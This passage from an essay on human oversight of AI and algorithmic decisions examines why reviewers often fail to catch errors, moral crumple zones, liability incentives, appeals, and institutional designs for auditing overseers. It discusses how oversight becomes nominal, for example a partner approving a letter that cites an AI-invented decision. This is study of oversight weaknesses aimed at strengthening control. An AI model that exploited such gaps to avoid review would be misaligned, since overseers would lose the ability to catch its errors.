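Green would therefore reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. Developers would first test how members of the public work with the algorithm, which is quick and carries little risk, and then run tests with the professionals who would use it. The agency could adopt the system only if the tests suggested that it would improve decisions and that people could perform the oversight. It would publish its case, obtain approval from the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring how staff used the system.

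Laux supports much of this but warns that written justifications can create an illusion of certainty when people disagree about what a good outcome is. Tests also take time and money, which would be hard to justify for an internal memo. Green confines the proposal to high-stakes government decisions, where a mistake can deprive someone of liberty or benefits. Private firms could also be expected to show that the reviews they rely on work, with testing in proportion to the potential harm.

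### Whether institutions really believe it

Milligan's complaint about an "illusion of governance" is partly about what people believe, and some of the clearest evidence of those beliefs comes from institutions defending their own systems. Green quotes Allegheny County's human services department, which claimed that its tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their discretion. The evaluation that found staff overriding errors gives this claim some support, but workers' willingness to overrule the tool doesn't show how many of its errors they notice.

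Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion" that staff would review. If staff usually follow the algorithm because it is supposed to be more objective than they are, their review can't offer much protection.

These public statements come from bodies under criticism, which may have been less confident in private. Laux cites research by Aoki suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is in the loop. This is closer to direct evidence, but it concerns the public rather than company boards. A specialist quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea", but this is an impression unsupported by any count.

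*Checking, checking* (Sandle, September 2026) cites recent survey findings as a reason not to treat human oversight as a guaranteed safeguard. Surveys can show how many firms review AI output and how much their managers trust the result. To establish false assurance, a survey would also need to ask what evidence that trust rests on, and to establish overconfidence, it would need to compare managers' estimates with measured detection rates in the same firms. If managers estimated that reviewers caught 80% of errors, but the reviewers caught only 30% of planted errors, the comparison would measure that overconfidence directly. Asking "Are you confident in your human review process?" can't do this, because managers at a firm with excellent reviewers and at a firm with poor ones could both answer yes.

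### How blame protects the safeguard

After a serious failure, an institution should doubt its review process, but it can blame the reviewer instead. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest the technical system takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation, even though that person may have had little control over it.

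Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made matters worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, so they inferred it from another tank. They were misled because that tank stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filter whose blockage set off the accident. Early news reports still concentrated on human error. Elish argues that the focus on the operators drew attention away from the people who had designed and run the plant, but doesn't claim that the operators were blameless.

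Green describes a similar response in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and the police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The investigators should have checked the match, but the chief and the companies had given them a tool that, as the chief had acknowledged, was wrong 96% of the time.

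The law partner was better placed than the reactor operators, because a legal database would have settled the question in minutes. Blaming the partner is therefore at least partly fair. It would be less fair to blame a junior employee who had to approve 200 drafts a day and had no say in the number. In either case, the firm can discipline someone, send a memo and leave "human review: yes" in the risk register. It then treats the error as one person's failure to operate the control, when the error should have reduced confidence in the control itself.

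### What a named reviewer still provides

Human review serves purposes besides catching errors, and some of them survive even when the reviewer is passive. The most durable is the power to stop the system. If a client phones to say that a letter looks wrong, the partner can hold back the next one, even if they read the first carelessly. Somebody still has to notice the problem, but it would be reckless to remove this power just because reviewers are poor at noticing problems themselves.

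A named reviewer also gives the client someone to hold responsible. The partner's name stays in the log whether or not the partner read the letter, and the client may be able to claim compensation from the firm. This helps the client, but only after the harm has occurred. Elish's work suggests that the arrangement is fair to the reviewer only if the reviewer had the time and means to check.

The possibility of liability is also supposed to encourage checking. Htin explains the Learned Hand formula, which American courts often use to decide whether someone was negligent. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

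B < P × L

Suppose looking up the eleven decisions takes 22 minutes and costs $110. The letter has a 2% chance of containing an invented decision, the lookup would find it 90% of the time, and sending the letter with an invented decision in it would cause a loss of $50,000. The lookup prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × $50,000, or $900. That is more than the $110 it costs, so a partner who skips it is probably negligent.

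But the partner's incentive also depends on whether anyone discovers the mistake. If only one bad letter in ten is discovered and the partner then pays the whole loss, the lookup saves the partner an expected $90, which is less than it costs. If half are discovered, it saves $450. Liability therefore works best where opponents or clients are likely to find the mistake, and poorly for internal reports that nobody checks again. Even a strong incentive doesn't help a reviewer who is unable to check the output. Htin gives the example of an AI tool that finds tumours from patterns no doctor can see, where the burden of checking is effectively infinite.

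An appeals process can still work after a passive first review, as long as the second review is active. Laux points to Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. In 2022 the board ordered Meta to restore a post that the company's partly automated system had removed, and its review was valuable however carefully anyone had examined the post the first time. Appeals help less when the affected person can't see the error. A client who doesn't know that a decision is invented has no reason to complain, and Green notes that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal even when they have a right to.

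Many people want a human to make important decisions because a person can consider circumstances that a fixed rule ignores. This reason does not apply when a recruiter approves an AI ranking without reading the applications. The recruiter has not considered any candidate's circumstances, so the decision is still automated even though it carries the recruiter's name.

### Institutions that expect reviewers to fail

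Laux starts from the assumption that some overseers will be incompetent, tired or badly motivated, and asks how an institution can work despite that. The idea comes from democratic theory. Elections and independent courts build distrust of officials into the system, which gives citizens better grounds for trusting it. Laux distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision before it takes effect, such as the law partner, from those who examine it afterwards, such as auditors and appeal bodies.

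Six principles follow. Institutions should justify their oversight with evidence, rotate the people who audit it and make some decisions collectively. They should also limit the power of each oversight body, let affected people challenge decisions, and publish how the oversight works and how well it performs. In the law firm, for example, someone outside the partner's team could re-check a sample of approved letters and report the results directly to the board instead of through the risk register.

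The principles can conflict. Rotating auditors gives them less reason to please a client who might rehire them, but it also removes them just as they are learning the system. Laux expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives more reliably than their competence, and offers them as a design for public bodies, not as tested remedies. Laux also recommends that technical standards under the AI Act require organisations to disclose how well their overseers perform, which would directly address the gap in Article 14.

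Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, reach a similar conclusion from the study of safety. They call it "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer is formally in charge but "lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgment". The reviewer may be short of time, expertise, evidence or authority, or have no incentive to use them. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that a record of such a review is little evidence that the organisation could have detected or stopped an error. Their article is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common the problem is.

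Oversight can fail even when the reviewer has the capacity to check. The law partner had the expertise, the authority and a legal database, and could have found 22 minutes for the lookup by delaying the other letters. The oversight wasn't fictional in Kasneci and Kasneci's sense, but it failed because nothing in the procedure required the partner to do the lookup. A firm that checks only whether its reviewers are qualified and well supported could miss this.

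Kasneci and Kasneci also propose measurements: the average review time, how often reviewers override or escalate outputs, and the share of planted errors they catch. Only the last is a detection rate. Review time is a poor substitute for it, since the freelancers in Recchia's experiment researched each question for about 20 minutes and did no better than the AI alone. Override rates include needless corrections as well as good ones. Kasneci and Kasneci also propose a written justification in the reviewer's own words, but this may reveal less than it seems to, because most of the specialists in Herdağdelen's experiment repeated the AI agent's arguments when explaining their choices.
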